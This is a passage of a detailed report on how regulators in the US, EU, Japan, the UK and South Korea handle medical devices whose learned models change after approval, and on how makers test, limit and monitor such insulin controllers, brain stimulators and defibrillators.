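Releasing a bad model could do more harm than the delay. If the retrained version missed one episode in 100 and nobody noticed for six months, there would be 20 extra missed episodes. On these numbers, six months of outside review would be worth the delay if more than about one review in nine stopped a model this bad.

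The maker still tests the model under a change control plan, so the comparison should count only bad models that would pass the maker's tests but fail the FDA's review. One in nine seems far too high for a rhythm detector tested on thousands of recorded episodes, but it is harder to judge for an insulin model tested mostly in simulation. A company can misjudge its own evidence, but it is unclear how often FDA reviewers stop a bad update that the maker believed was safe.

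A device can adapt treatment to each patient without changing its method. The iLet pump adjusts its doses to each user by a fixed procedure, so a regulator can lock the procedure and still let the treatment change. This addresses the argument for learning devices that a single locked model may suit nobody perfectly and that each patient's needs change.

The same case is harder to make for a defibrillator. An insulin pump gets many chances a day to correct itself, but dangerous rhythms are so rare that a defibrillator would learn very little from its own wearer about its most important decision.

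## How do regulators outside the United States treat devices that change after approval?

An FDA-authorised change control plan has no legal force outside the United States. Companies sell the same implants in many countries, so a company that retrains a model may have to justify the update several times, under rules that differ on which changes need approval and who decides.

### The European Union: two laws and one notified body

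In the European Union, the maker of a higher-risk medical device pays a notified body, rather than a central agency, to check the device against EU law. Notified bodies are independent organisations designated by national governments. If the device passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lets the maker sell it throughout the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies for medical devices and reports diverging practices and unpredictable timelines. One notified body might therefore accept a change that another would refuse.

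Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, pacemakers and brain stimulators are in Class III, the highest-risk class. Closed-loop systems are too, so the kind of insulin controller that the FDA puts in Class II gets Europe's strictest review. The maker of a Class III device needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. The notified body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or assess the device again. A retrained model would nearly always need approval.

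"Significant change" has a narrower legal meaning for devices still sold under certificates issued before the regulation. Manufacturers can keep selling Class III devices in this group until the end of 2027, but only if they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. A company with an older stimulator therefore has a reason to avoid retraining its model, even if a retrained one would be safer.

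The EU's AI Act adds a second test for AI in medical devices that need review by a notified body. It classifies this AI as "high-risk" and requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the maker determined it in advance, the notified body assessed it at the start, and the technical documentation describes it.

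The official guidance on how the two laws fit together is MDCG (2025), a set of questions and answers from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national regulators. It concludes that a change exempt under Article 43(4) should not count as a change to the certified device under the Medical Device Regulation either, so one advance assessment would satisfy both laws. The maker would have to specify the changes clearly, state the expected performance at the start, and explain how it will validate and manage what happens later.

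This reading is generous and may not hold. The guidance isn't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the laws mean. The Commission still has to write general guidelines on substantial modifications, and the MDCG would then have to work out how they apply to medical devices. The guidance also lacks a detailed template for a change plan. The MDCG expected to base future EU guidance on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators agree on common approaches. The IMDRF has since adopted a guideline on change plans, according to RAPS.

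### What applies in late 2026

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties now start on August 2, 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*), a year later than planned.

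Some of the postponed duties would be particularly useful for a device that learns. The maker would have to build in automatic logging for the system's lifetime, which could help investigators tell whether a change came from learning or tampering. Human oversight would include operating limits that the system can't override, like the separate dose limiter in the imaginary insulin pump.

The delay also seems to postpone the exemption for changes determined in advance. That exemption, in Article 43(4), covers only high-risk systems, and according to the MDCG, AI in a medical device doesn't count as high-risk until the relevant part of the Act applies. If the MDCG is right, no implant can use the exemption before August 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to follow the ordinary rule on changes in the Medical Device Regulation, which has no explicit provision for change plans.

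The AI Act will give makers another reason not to change old devices. A device sold before the Act's high-risk duties take effect is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The MDCG explained this using the original 2027 date, but the same reasoning should apply to 2028. A maker that substantially improved an old detector in 2029 could therefore make it subject to those duties.

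The Commission proposed a more direct solution in its revision of the device rules, published on December 16, 2025. Notified bodies would have to sort changes into those a manufacturer can make without telling them, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would agree on a predetermined change control plan. This would put such plans into device law itself, whether or not a device learns continuously.

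If the proposal became law, makers might still have to wait to benefit from it. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) points out that notified bodies would first have to update their procedures and often their contracts with makers.

The proposal would also stop most of the AI Act from applying directly to medical devices. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected that idea in their Omnibus deal on May 7, 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. After the deal, MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* described the revision of the device rules as critical to addressing the trade association's remaining concerns.

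That revision isn't law yet. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records support from several governments for a single set of rules on AI devices, though some wanted more specific AI requirements. The Council had not settled its position, and Parliament was aiming for a vote in early 2027. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026.

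TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, responded that reducing independent checks and exempting devices from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from those checks, but the concern is reasonable for devices that change. Certificates now last at most five years, so someone outside the company must review the accumulated changes by a fixed date. The Commission would replace these renewals with periodic reviews in proportion to risk. For an implant with a learned model, that would be an improvement only if the reviews were more frequent or more thorough than current renewals.

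### Japan: confirm the plan, then notify

Since 2020, Japan has let makers agree on improvements in advance under a scheme called Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice, or IDATEN. Emergo by UL's *Amendments to the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act in Japan* (2024) traces it to a 2019 amendment to the country's main law on drugs and devices. Japan's device reviewer, PMDA, intends it for devices that makers improve repeatedly and for AI software whose performance keeps changing.

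A diagram in EBC's *2022 Board of Representatives Medical Devices Regulatory Affairs Subcommittee Report* (2023), from a European business group in Japan, shows the steps. Ordinarily, a maker collects clinical data, applies for a partial change to its approval and waits for a decision. Under IDATEN, it first submits a change plan for confirmation, then collects the data the plan calls for. If the data show the planned results, it can notify the authorities of the change instead of applying for approval.

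Japan's regulator, like the US one, reviews the plan in advance and relies on the maker to follow it. But the Japanese authorities receive a notice of the change, while a US maker can usually keep its reasoning in its own files. Japan's scheme may also cover more kinds of change, since the EBC diagram gives additional indications (new medical uses) as an example of a planned change, whereas US law requires the device to keep its intended use.

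It is unclear whether any implant has changed under IDATEN. A PMDA list of official notices includes examples of change plans from December 2023, but these are for "program medical devices", Japan's term for software that is itself a medical device. PMDA also publishes a list of approved software that marks products developed using AI. That list covers only devices whose official category identifies them as software, so it would probably not include a stimulator containing a learned model.

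The Japanese device industry is still discussing how best to use IDATEN. JFMDA's *Final Study Report for Review of SaMD utilizing AI* (2026) examines this question and how far regulators need the concept of "product identification" for AI software. Product identification is harder for a model that changes often, because the name on an approval may cover software whose behavior has changed.

### The UK: shared principles and trials, but no legal route yet

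The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) helped to develop the idea of change plans before it had a law to put them into. In October 2023 it published five principles jointly with the FDA and Health Canada, in MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023):

- The plan is focused and bounded, with specific changes that stay within the device's original intended use.
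- Risk guides the plan from start to finish.
- Evidence shows that the benefits continue to outweigh the risks.
- Users and others affected get clear information about the changes and the device's performance.
- The maker manages the plan over the whole life of the product.

A bounded plan includes a way to detect a change that fails its performance criteria and to stop or reverse it. This condition is hard to meet for an implant that only a clinic can update. The principles don't set an acceptable error rate or a sufficient amount of testing, so all three regulators could apply them faithfully to the same plan and still reach different decisions.

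The MHRA has been trying out change plans in its AI Airlock, a programme launched in 2024 in which companies and regulators work through problems with real products. The second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, took seven technologies from 51 applicants, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The agency describes tools for clinical note-taking, cancer diagnosis, detecting rare eye diseases and helping to manage obesity, among others. None of these is an implant or a closed-loop treatment.

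The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes a trial in which NHS England applied a change plan to a tool based on a large language model. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* covers a workshop the agency held on February 11, 2026 about change plans and monitoring after sale. Exercises like these can show whether a plan is clear enough to follow, but not whether a clinic could reverse a bad update in a patient's brain stimulator.

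Upcoming changes to the UK rules are intended to include change plans, according to the NHS account. For now, a maker in Great Britain has to use the ordinary process, in which an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, reviews important changes to high-risk devices. Great Britain also accepts many devices with EU certificates, so a European decision can determine which version British patients get. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules, so the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the Commission's proposal considers whether each amendment would widen or narrow the gap between the rules in Northern Ireland and those in Great Britain.

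### South Korea: change plans in a law for digital devices

South Korea passed its Digital Medical Products Act in January 2024, and the Act took effect a year later. Slides from the regulator, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, list simpler procedures for changing AI devices, including change control plans, as one of the Act's aims (IMDRF, 2024). Article 11 covers permission for changes (MFDS, 2024, English version).

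The regulatory software company RegDesk describes the Korean arrangement as similar to the American one. Once the ministry approves a plan, a manufacturer can update its algorithm within the agreed limits without seeking full approval each time. Significant changes that could affect patient safety still need review. Almost any retraining of a model that controls treatment could affect safety, so if the ministry applied this condition strictly, a plan would spare the maker of an insulin controller few reviews. As with IDATEN, it is unclear whether any implant has used the Korean route.

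### One retrained model in three places

Suppose a company sells an implanted stimulator for epilepsy. A learned model monitors the patient's brain signals and triggers a short burst of current when it detects the start of a seizure. On the company's test recordings, version 1 of the model detects 90% of seizures and gives 20 unnecessary bursts a day. Engineers retrain the model on another year of recordings without changing the electrodes, inputs or current limits. Version 2 detects 94% of seizures but gives 25 unnecessary bursts a day.

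For a patient with ten seizures a month, version 2 would detect one extra seizure about every ten weeks and deliver about 150 extra bursts a month. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the bursts bother patients and how often a burst stops a seizure. Regulators could reasonably disagree even with identical evidence.

| Place | What the company can agree in advance | Who checks version 2 | What is unsettled |
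|---|---|---|---|
| EU, December 2026 | Nothing explicit in device law | The notified body, before release | How much new evidence a particular notified body will want |
| EU, from August 2028 if the law stays the same | Changes described at the first assessment | The company, if the exemption applies | Whether the exemption covers retraining by engineers |
| Japan | A change plan that the authorities confirm | The company, which then notifies the authorities | How to write a plan for a learned model in an implant |
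| Great Britain | No statutory change plan yet | An approved body, or a notified body if the device has an EU certificate | When new rules will arrive and whether they will suit implants |

The uncertainty about the EU in 2028 comes from the wording of Article 43(4), whose exemption covers systems that "continue to learn" after sale. The company's stimulator doesn't, because its model is locked between releases. Read literally, the exemption would perversely cover a stimulator that retrained itself every night but not one whose updates people had checked.

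The company could reasonably reply that a planned retraining might fall outside the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification anyway, because the definition covers only changes that the maker didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment. But this argument wouldn't settle the matter under the Medical Device Regulation. The MDCG linked its conclusion about that regulation to the exemption for learning systems, so a notified body could still insist on approving version 2 as a change to the device. The Commission's proposal would largely remove this difficulty by letting notified bodies agree on change plans for any device.

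In Japan, the result depends on what the company committed to in its plan. Version 2 would pass if the plan required at least 92% detection and no more than 30 unnecessary bursts a day, but it would fail if the limit were 22 bursts. The company would then have to apply for ordinary approval. It couldn't reasonably argue afterwards that the extra detections justified the unnecessary bursts, because a plan is meant to settle that question before anyone sees the results.

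In the UK, the answer depends partly on where the patient lives. A clinic in Belfast would follow the EU decision. A clinic in Glasgow might use the same version if the company sold the stimulator there under its EU certificate, or a different version if the stimulator had a separate British approval.

### When one implant runs different versions

Implants already run different software in different countries. Medtronic listed some of its radio-link fixes as available in other countries only about a year after their US release. If the software includes a learned model, these differences could affect treatment as well as security.

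A patient from Osaka whose implant runs version 2 of its software might need help at a hospital in Munich that has only dealt with version 1. The hospital's device programmer would have to recognise the newer software, display its settings correctly and avoid replacing it with the local version. A sensible manufacturer would therefore make every programmer able to read all the versions in use, even those it can't install in that country.

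Each extra version also makes maintenance harder. If the company supports three versions on two models of stimulator, it has six combinations to test every time it fixes a security flaw. It could avoid this by releasing version 2 only after every regulator had accepted it, but then all patients would have to wait for the slowest regulator. With 5,000 patients each having ten seizures a month, a six-month wait would mean about 12,000 more undetected seizures, if the test results carried over to daily life.

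Releasing the update country by country has the advantage of working like an unplanned staged release. If 4,000 patients in Japan got version 2 first, the company would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any problem that affected one patient in 1,300. European reviewers could then use the Japanese results. But nobody would have chosen the Japanese patients as a test group, and the patients might not know they were serving as one.

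If the stimulator retrained itself, regulators would have to agree on how much its model could change, rather than on a fixed version. If Japan allowed more change than the EU did, the company would need different limits for each market, and a patient who moved from Osaka to Munich might arrive with a model that already exceeded the EU limits.

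## Can a controller that learns be tested before it is released?

Even if regulators agree on how far a learning device may change, its maker must still show that the device is safe everywhere within that range. Old recordings and small trials leave gaps in the evidence, so makers need other tests to run before a new version reaches patients.

### Simulated patients

The best-known simulator for insulin controllers comes from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. In January 2008, the FDA accepted it in place of animal trials for closed-loop insulin studies. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that the agency allowed a human trial in April 2008 on simulated evidence alone.

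In the simulator, the controller receives a glucose reading from a virtual sensor and chooses an insulin dose, which a virtual pump delivers. Equations calculate how food passes through the stomach and gut, how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood, and how the liver and muscles respond. Each virtual patient is a set of 26 numbers, including how strongly insulin acts on the liver. The 2008 version had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its virtual sensor had a time lag, calibration errors and random noise.

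A maker can expose virtual patients to dangerous situations without hurting anyone. It can also run an old and a new model on the same virtual patient on the same day, which no trial can do with a real one. But Kovatchev and colleagues warn that good simulated results don't guarantee good results in people, and describe simulation as a step before clinical trials rather than a substitute for them.

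The virtual patients differ from real ones in ways that matter for safety. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain that the 2008 version based the variation between patients on data from adults without diabetes. It also described low glucose poorly. Insulin acts more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level, and the old simulator left this out, so it probably made some overdoses look milder than they would be in a real patient. The 2013 version corrected this and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

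Both versions had been validated for only one meal. A virtual patient's sensitivity to insulin never changed, so the same breakfast had the same effect every day. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues extended the range to a full day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018). According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, their version includes changes in insulin sensitivity during the day and the early-morning rise in glucose that many patients have. These additions help test a fixed controller, but a controller that learns may adapt over weeks or months. A simulator validated for one day can't show whether that controller would adapt correctly to puberty, a new job or a long illness.

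The simulator also leaves out physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. *Stochastic virtual population in type 1 diabetes* points out that stress, mood and mistakes in reported meals are hard to model too.

A neural network trained on a patient's own records could serve as a "digital twin" for testing a controller, but accurate forecasts do not make it a reliable substitute for the patient. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, tested such networks with data from 13 people in Manchester and 12 in a separate American dataset. The networks with the smallest errors on the next glucose reading did not respond reliably to insulin. Some configurations predicted that more insulin would raise glucose. People often take insulin when their glucose is already rising, so a network can learn that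 the two go together without learning that insulin lowers glucose.

Repeating the last reading gave more accurate forecasts than every network at one and two hours ahead, even though that method can't represent any effect of treatment. Penalising the networks during training for responding in the wrong direction improved their response to insulin, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether the size and timing of the response were realistic. A manufacturer that tested doses on a digital twin chosen only for its forecasting accuracy could approve a dangerous controller.

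### Checking every case

A simulation covers only the situations someone runs. Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a model of a device can break a stated rule. For a basic pacemaker, the rule might be that no more than one second passes without a natural heartbeat or a pulse from the device. A program called a model checker works through every order and timing of events that the model allows. If the rule can fail, the checker produces a sequence of events that breaks it, which engineers can study.

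Pacemakers became a common test case because Boston Scientific published the specification of an older model, and McMaster University set it as a challenge for researchers in 2007. *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013) explains that timing is central to the problem because a pulse at the wrong moment may be fatal.

Researchers have to model the heart as well as the pacemaker, because some faults arise only when the two interact. In pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, for example, a pulse in the lower chambers travels backwards to the upper ones, and the pacemaker senses it as a natural beat. It then paces the lower chambers again, and the cycle repeats at a dangerously fast rate. A 2012 model built in a checker called UPPAAL covered this problem, according to *Show, Don't Tell* (2024).

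Defibrillators are harder to model because they analyse the changing shape of the heart's signal as well as the timing of beats. *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2015) presents the first formal model of a heart and defibrillator working together that covers both. It proves that a finite set of states can represent the model's infinitely many signal values, which makes an exhaustive check possible in principle.

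Simple heart models often allow behaviour that a real heart cannot produce. *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) notes that engineers must therefore use a more realistic model to recheck any problem they find, because it may be a false alarm. A pass is more informative, because a rule that holds for everything the simple model can do also holds for a real heart, provided the model includes everything a real heart can do.

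A proof is useful only if the rule and the models are correct. It doesn't show that a one-second limit is medically right or that the finished firmware matches the model. Translating a written requirement into logic is difficult, and *Show, Don't Tell* proposes learning the pacemaker's logic from expert demonstrations instead. That would avoid translation mistakes, but it would also remove the independent statement of correct pacemaker behavior that a checker needs.

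No short rule defines the right dose for a learned insulin controller, and its network may have too many parameters to be checked in every state. But the maker can verify a simple dose limiter around the network. The maker would need to prove that the pump never gives more than the limit, whatever dose the network proposes, even a nonsensical one. Tests alone couldn't rule out an occasional failure of the limiter, but a proof would cover every input to the code as modelled.

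### When every dose is allowed but the total is not

A dose limiter is a type of run-time monitor, a separate component that tracks a controller in use and overrides it when it is about to cross a limit. The monitor should be simple enough to check thoroughly, even when the controller isn't.

The choice of limit matters. Suppose a limiter allows at most 0.5 units of extra insulin every five minutes. For a typical user, one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, so a 0.5-unit dose lowers it by 20 mg/dL. If the user starts at 200 mg/dL, one dose is harmless.

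But injected insulin takes more than an hour to have most of its effect. If glucose still reads near 200 and the controller keeps giving the largest permitted dose, it will deliver eight doses in 40 minutes. Every dose is within the limit, but they add up to 4 units, a build-up doctors call "insulin stacking". Those 4 units will eventually lower glucose by 160, to 40 mg/dL, which could cause a seizure.

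The imaginary pump's limiter prevents this by capping the extra insulin still active in the body at 2 units. It would stop the controller after four doses, and glucose would settle at about 120.

This protection depends on how fast insulin is assumed to wear off in the limiter's calculation. Suppose the calculation has each dose fading steadily over four hours, but in one patient it takes six. A slow, fatty meal keeps this patient's glucose at about 180 mg/dL all evening, and the controller gives 1 unit an hour. The limiter counts 2 active units, but the true figure rises to 3. Once the patient has absorbed the meal, those 3 units lower glucose by 40 mg/dL each, to 60. If each unit lowers it by 50 instead, glucose falls to 30.

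A monitor can also forecast danger instead of applying a fixed limit. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) describes monitors tuned to individual patients. Most earlier methods, according to the paper, reacted only once glucose was too high or too low. In *KnowSafe* (2023), Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues combined medical rules with learned forecasts to predict the effects of controller faults and correct the dose. Their system missed no hazards in tests on two simulated insulin systems and two sets of patient data. This result is encouraging, but a forecasting monitor is more complicated than a dose cap, and part of it is learned.

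### Learned controllers with and without a safeguard

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight methods for training an insulin controller by trial and error in simulation. All eight penalise dangerous outcomes. The controllers recommend mealtime doses, correction doses and food, while the background insulin rate stays fixed.

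Each controller trained on one virtual patient and then treated nine others of the same age group and diabetes type. With seven of the eight methods, the training patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83% to 89% of the time, but the new patients' was in that range for only 74% to 78%. The eighth method had failed even in training. A manufacturer would train on many more patients, so the drop would probably be smaller in practice. Still, the result shows that a controller can meet its safety limits throughout training and then break them with a new patient.

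Kwon and colleagues then added two kinds of safeguard, which they call shields. One follows fixed rules based on current glucose and active insulin. The other uses a neural network to forecast glucose for up to two hours after each possible action, and steers the controller away from actions that look dangerous. The table gives results for two of the better training methods, tested on new virtual patients with type 1 diabetes.

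| Training method and shield | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, forecasting shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
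| PPO-Lag, forecasting shield | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

For type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules reduced low-glucose events but increased high-glucose events and the overall risk index with all eight methods. These rules could also recommend food and extra insulin, so they sometimes pushed glucose from one extreme to the other. A plain dose limiter can only reduce insulin, so these results don't show that every fixed limit does more harm than good.

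The forecasting shield did better overall, but it is also a learned model that needs testing. Kwon and colleagues prove that the shield keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with a stated probability if its forecasts are rarely too high by more than a set margin. The shield uses a threshold of 80 mg/dL, so the margin is 10. But on test patients with type 1 diabetes, the forecasts were off by an average of about 13 mg/dL for adults and 30 for children. The proof is correct, but its assumption would often fail for these patients, especially the children.

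*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on 10 adult and 10 child virtual patients. The system simulates possible dosing plans 30 minutes ahead and rejects any predicted to take glucose below 54 mg/dL. If every plan fails, a formula scales the dose down. For example, if glucose has just fallen from 100 to 90 mg/dL, the formula cuts the dose by about 35%, or by 61% just after midnight. Below 54 mg/dL, it stops insulin completely.

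The adults spent 72.51% of the time in the target range, an increase of 2.54% over a baseline without these safeguards, and severe highs and lows did not become more common. The gain is small, and some of it may come from the planning rather than the safety limits. Each controller also practised on its own virtual patient for 400,000 five-minute steps, almost four years of simulated treatment, which is too long to let a controller learn by trial and error on a real patient.

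### Does a fixed outer limit make learning safe?

Engineers sometimes argue that a controller can learn freely as long as it operates within a fixed limit. The appeal is that the evidence for the limit still holds after the controller is retrained. The argument works fairly well for large overdoses of insulin, but only under certain conditions.

One condition of the guarantee is a working sensor. If a sensor read 250 mg/dL when the true level was 110, the imaginary limiter would allow its full 2 units, which would lower a typical user's glucose to 30. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 per unit, the guarantee of staying above 54 holds only if the sensor reads no more than 26 mg/dL too high. The limiter could block extra insulin after an implausible jump in the readings, but it couldn't detect a sensor that drifted slowly. A second sensor would help if the two were unlikely to fail in the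 same way.

A limiter also can't protect a patient from too little treatment, and a strict cap on insulin during an illness could even lead to ketoacidosis. A brain stimulator can have a minimum current as well as a maximum, as BrainSense does. A defibrillator has no safe middle setting, because an unnecessary shock hurts the patient and failing to deliver a needed one can kill. A maker could let an older, fixed detector order a shock even when the learned one would withhold it. The device would miss fewer dangerous rhythms, but it would deliver nearly all the unnecessary shocks of both detectors, which could defeat the purpose of using the learned one.

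The third difficulty is that patients differ widely in their response to insulin. Among the 13 people in the Manchester data, the recorded fall in glucose from one unit ranged from 14 to 72.7 mg/dL. Starting from 180 mg/dL, a 2-unit limit would let the most sensitive person's glucose fall to about 35, but the least sensitive person's only to 152. A single limit that kept everyone from falling below 54 would have to be about 1.7 units, although the least sensitive person could have 9 units without falling below 54.

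The best answer seems to be for a clinician to set a separate limit for each patient, as long as someone reviews it as the patient changes. Even then, the limit bounds only the worst result and does not control how often the patient comes close to it.

### What retraining can make worse

A retrained model can lose abilities that the old version had, which researchers call "catastrophic forgetting". *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that this can happen when engineers continue training a model on new cases alone, because it may adapt too strongly to them. Retraining on the old and new data together usually avoids this, but the old data may no longer be available, or the retraining may take too much computing. An implant that retrained itself overnight would face both problems, since it has little memory and a small battery.

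*MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of forgetting in medical language models trained on one task after another. Performance on earlier tasks fell across different underlying models and task orders. These systems process text, so the effect may differ in size in a rhythm detector, but the cause is the same.

Keeping a model locked can hurt its performance when the data change. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, a clinical model updated in response to such changes performed better than a locked version. The best schedule allowed an update every 120 days, using the previous 60 days of data. Longer training periods caused forgetting, so the researchers had to choose the amount of training carefully.

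*Learning, Potential, and Retention*, by FDA scientists (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), proposes three measures to separate these effects: how much an update improves results on current data, how much performance shifts because the data have changed, and how much the model keeps of what it knew. Suppose a detector finds 95% of episodes in last year's recordings but only 90% in this year's. After retraining, it finds 94% of this year's but only 92% of last year's. A maker that reported only the rise from 90% to 94% would hide the loss on older cases. In the paper's simulations, models steadily learned and retained knowledge when the patient population changed gradually, but had to trade one against the other when it changed quickly.

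An update can also introduce errors even if overall performance doesn't decline. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

| Patients | Episodes | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 9,500 | 95 (1%) | 35 (0.4%) |
| People with a rare inherited heart disease | 500 | 5 (1%) | 25 (5%) |
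| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 60 (0.6%) |

The new version misses 40% fewer episodes overall, but five times as many among people with the rare disease. At least 20 of its misses are negative flips. Someone with that disease whose defibrillator had worked well for years would be worse off after the update, and might have no way of knowing.

Makers should therefore compare the two versions case by case as well as on average, and report results for each important group. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes such a check on models that predict complications after surgery at US Veterans Affairs hospitals. The researchers measured the performance of original and updated models by race and sex every quarter for ten years. They updated the models when performance drifted across the whole population, a trigger that could easily miss a decline in one small group.

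Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors on cases the old model got right. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) examines whether an updated model keeps the old one's correct judgements about which of two patients is at higher risk. Standard methods rarely kept nearly all of these judgements, though training can include a penalty for losing them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* describes a method that also reduced new errors without losing overall accuracy, but it was tested on standard image collections rather than medical data.

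A rule against any new errors would be too strict, because it would block almost every improvement. A better rule might allow a few scattered new errors but reject an update that performed clearly worse for any identified group. If a patient had stored episodes, the maker could also replay them before updating that patient's implant.

### Which methods have reached patients

Authorised devices such as BrainSense and Control-IQ already include fixed safeguards. The Virginia and Padova simulator has supported permission to start human trials, an earlier and easier step than authorisation. The pacemaker and defibrillator proofs described here are research on models, and the insulin controllers trained by trial and error have been tested only on virtual patients.

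A different kind of learned insulin controller has reached small clinical trials. Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to imitate a dosing algorithm they already understood, so they could compare its doses directly with the algorithm's. In one trial, the network kept participants in the target range for almost the same amount of time as the original algorithm, according to the university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*.

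*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a later pilot trial by Pryor and colleagues, in which six adults spent a week using a network small enough to fit inside a pump. It needed about 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with 3,500 for the previous version. Its dose was within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's in 99% of cases, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

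Those differences are tiny but could add up. If every five-minute dose were 0.0317 units too high for four hours, the excess would be about 1.5 units, enough to lower a typical user's glucose by about 60 mg/dL. But some errors would cancel out, and the controller would respond as glucose fell. The pilot was far too small to confirm that these effects prevent serious harm.

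## Would monitoring after sale detect a device that had become less safe?

Trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms, so makers and regulators have to find them after a device goes on sale. If the device's software keeps changing, they also have to find the harms quickly, before new versions replace the one that caused them.

### How warnings reach the regulator

Most warnings begin when someone notices a problem. Suppose an insulin pump gives too much insulin overnight and its user wakes up in hospital. If the user or a nurse suspects the pump and tells the maker, the maker decides whether it has to file an adverse event report with the FDA. If everyone blames the user's small supper instead, the FDA receives no report. The maker usually has 30 days to file, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The FDA stores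 these reports in a public database called MAUDE.

| Source | What it can show | Why it might miss a model that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | Individual cases of suspected harm or malfunction | Someone has to suspect the device |
| Recalls | Faults that the maker or the FDA has decided to correct | They come only after someone has found the problem |
| Registries | Outcomes in a known group of patients | Hospitals may record the model of implant but not its software version |
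| Required studies | The answer to a specific safety question | The software may change before the results arrive |
| The maker's remote monitoring | Readings, alarms and treatment from many devices | A device may keep no record of an event it failed to detect |

Registries and required studies provide the number of patients at risk, which adverse event reports lack. A registry records who has a type of device and what happens to them later. If it follows 20,000 people with a defibrillator for a year and 40 need an unplanned replacement, the rate is 2 per 1,000 patient-years.

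The FDA can make a follow-up study a condition of premarket approval. For some Class II and Class III devices, including many long-term implants, it can also order postmarket surveillance, which is the collection and analysis of safety information once a device is in use. These studies work well for problems that develop slowly, such as leads that break after several years. They are less useful for a model that the maker retrains every year, because patients may be using a model two versions newer by the time the study ends.

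### What the reports leave out

An engineer investigating a report about a learned device needs to know which software version was running, what input the model received and whether its output contributed to the harm. A serial number identifies an implant but not the software version it was running at the time. The input may have been a few seconds of heart signal that the device has since overwritten. A wrong insulin dose could come from the model, a bad sensor or a meal that the user entered incorrectly.

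In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied how well the FDA's reports cover AI devices. They linked 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 reports and a home blood glucose meter for 275, together 63% of the total. This doesn't show that either product is unusually dangerous, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting and the database doesn't show how often people use each device.

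Reports about AI devices were less complete than reports about medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
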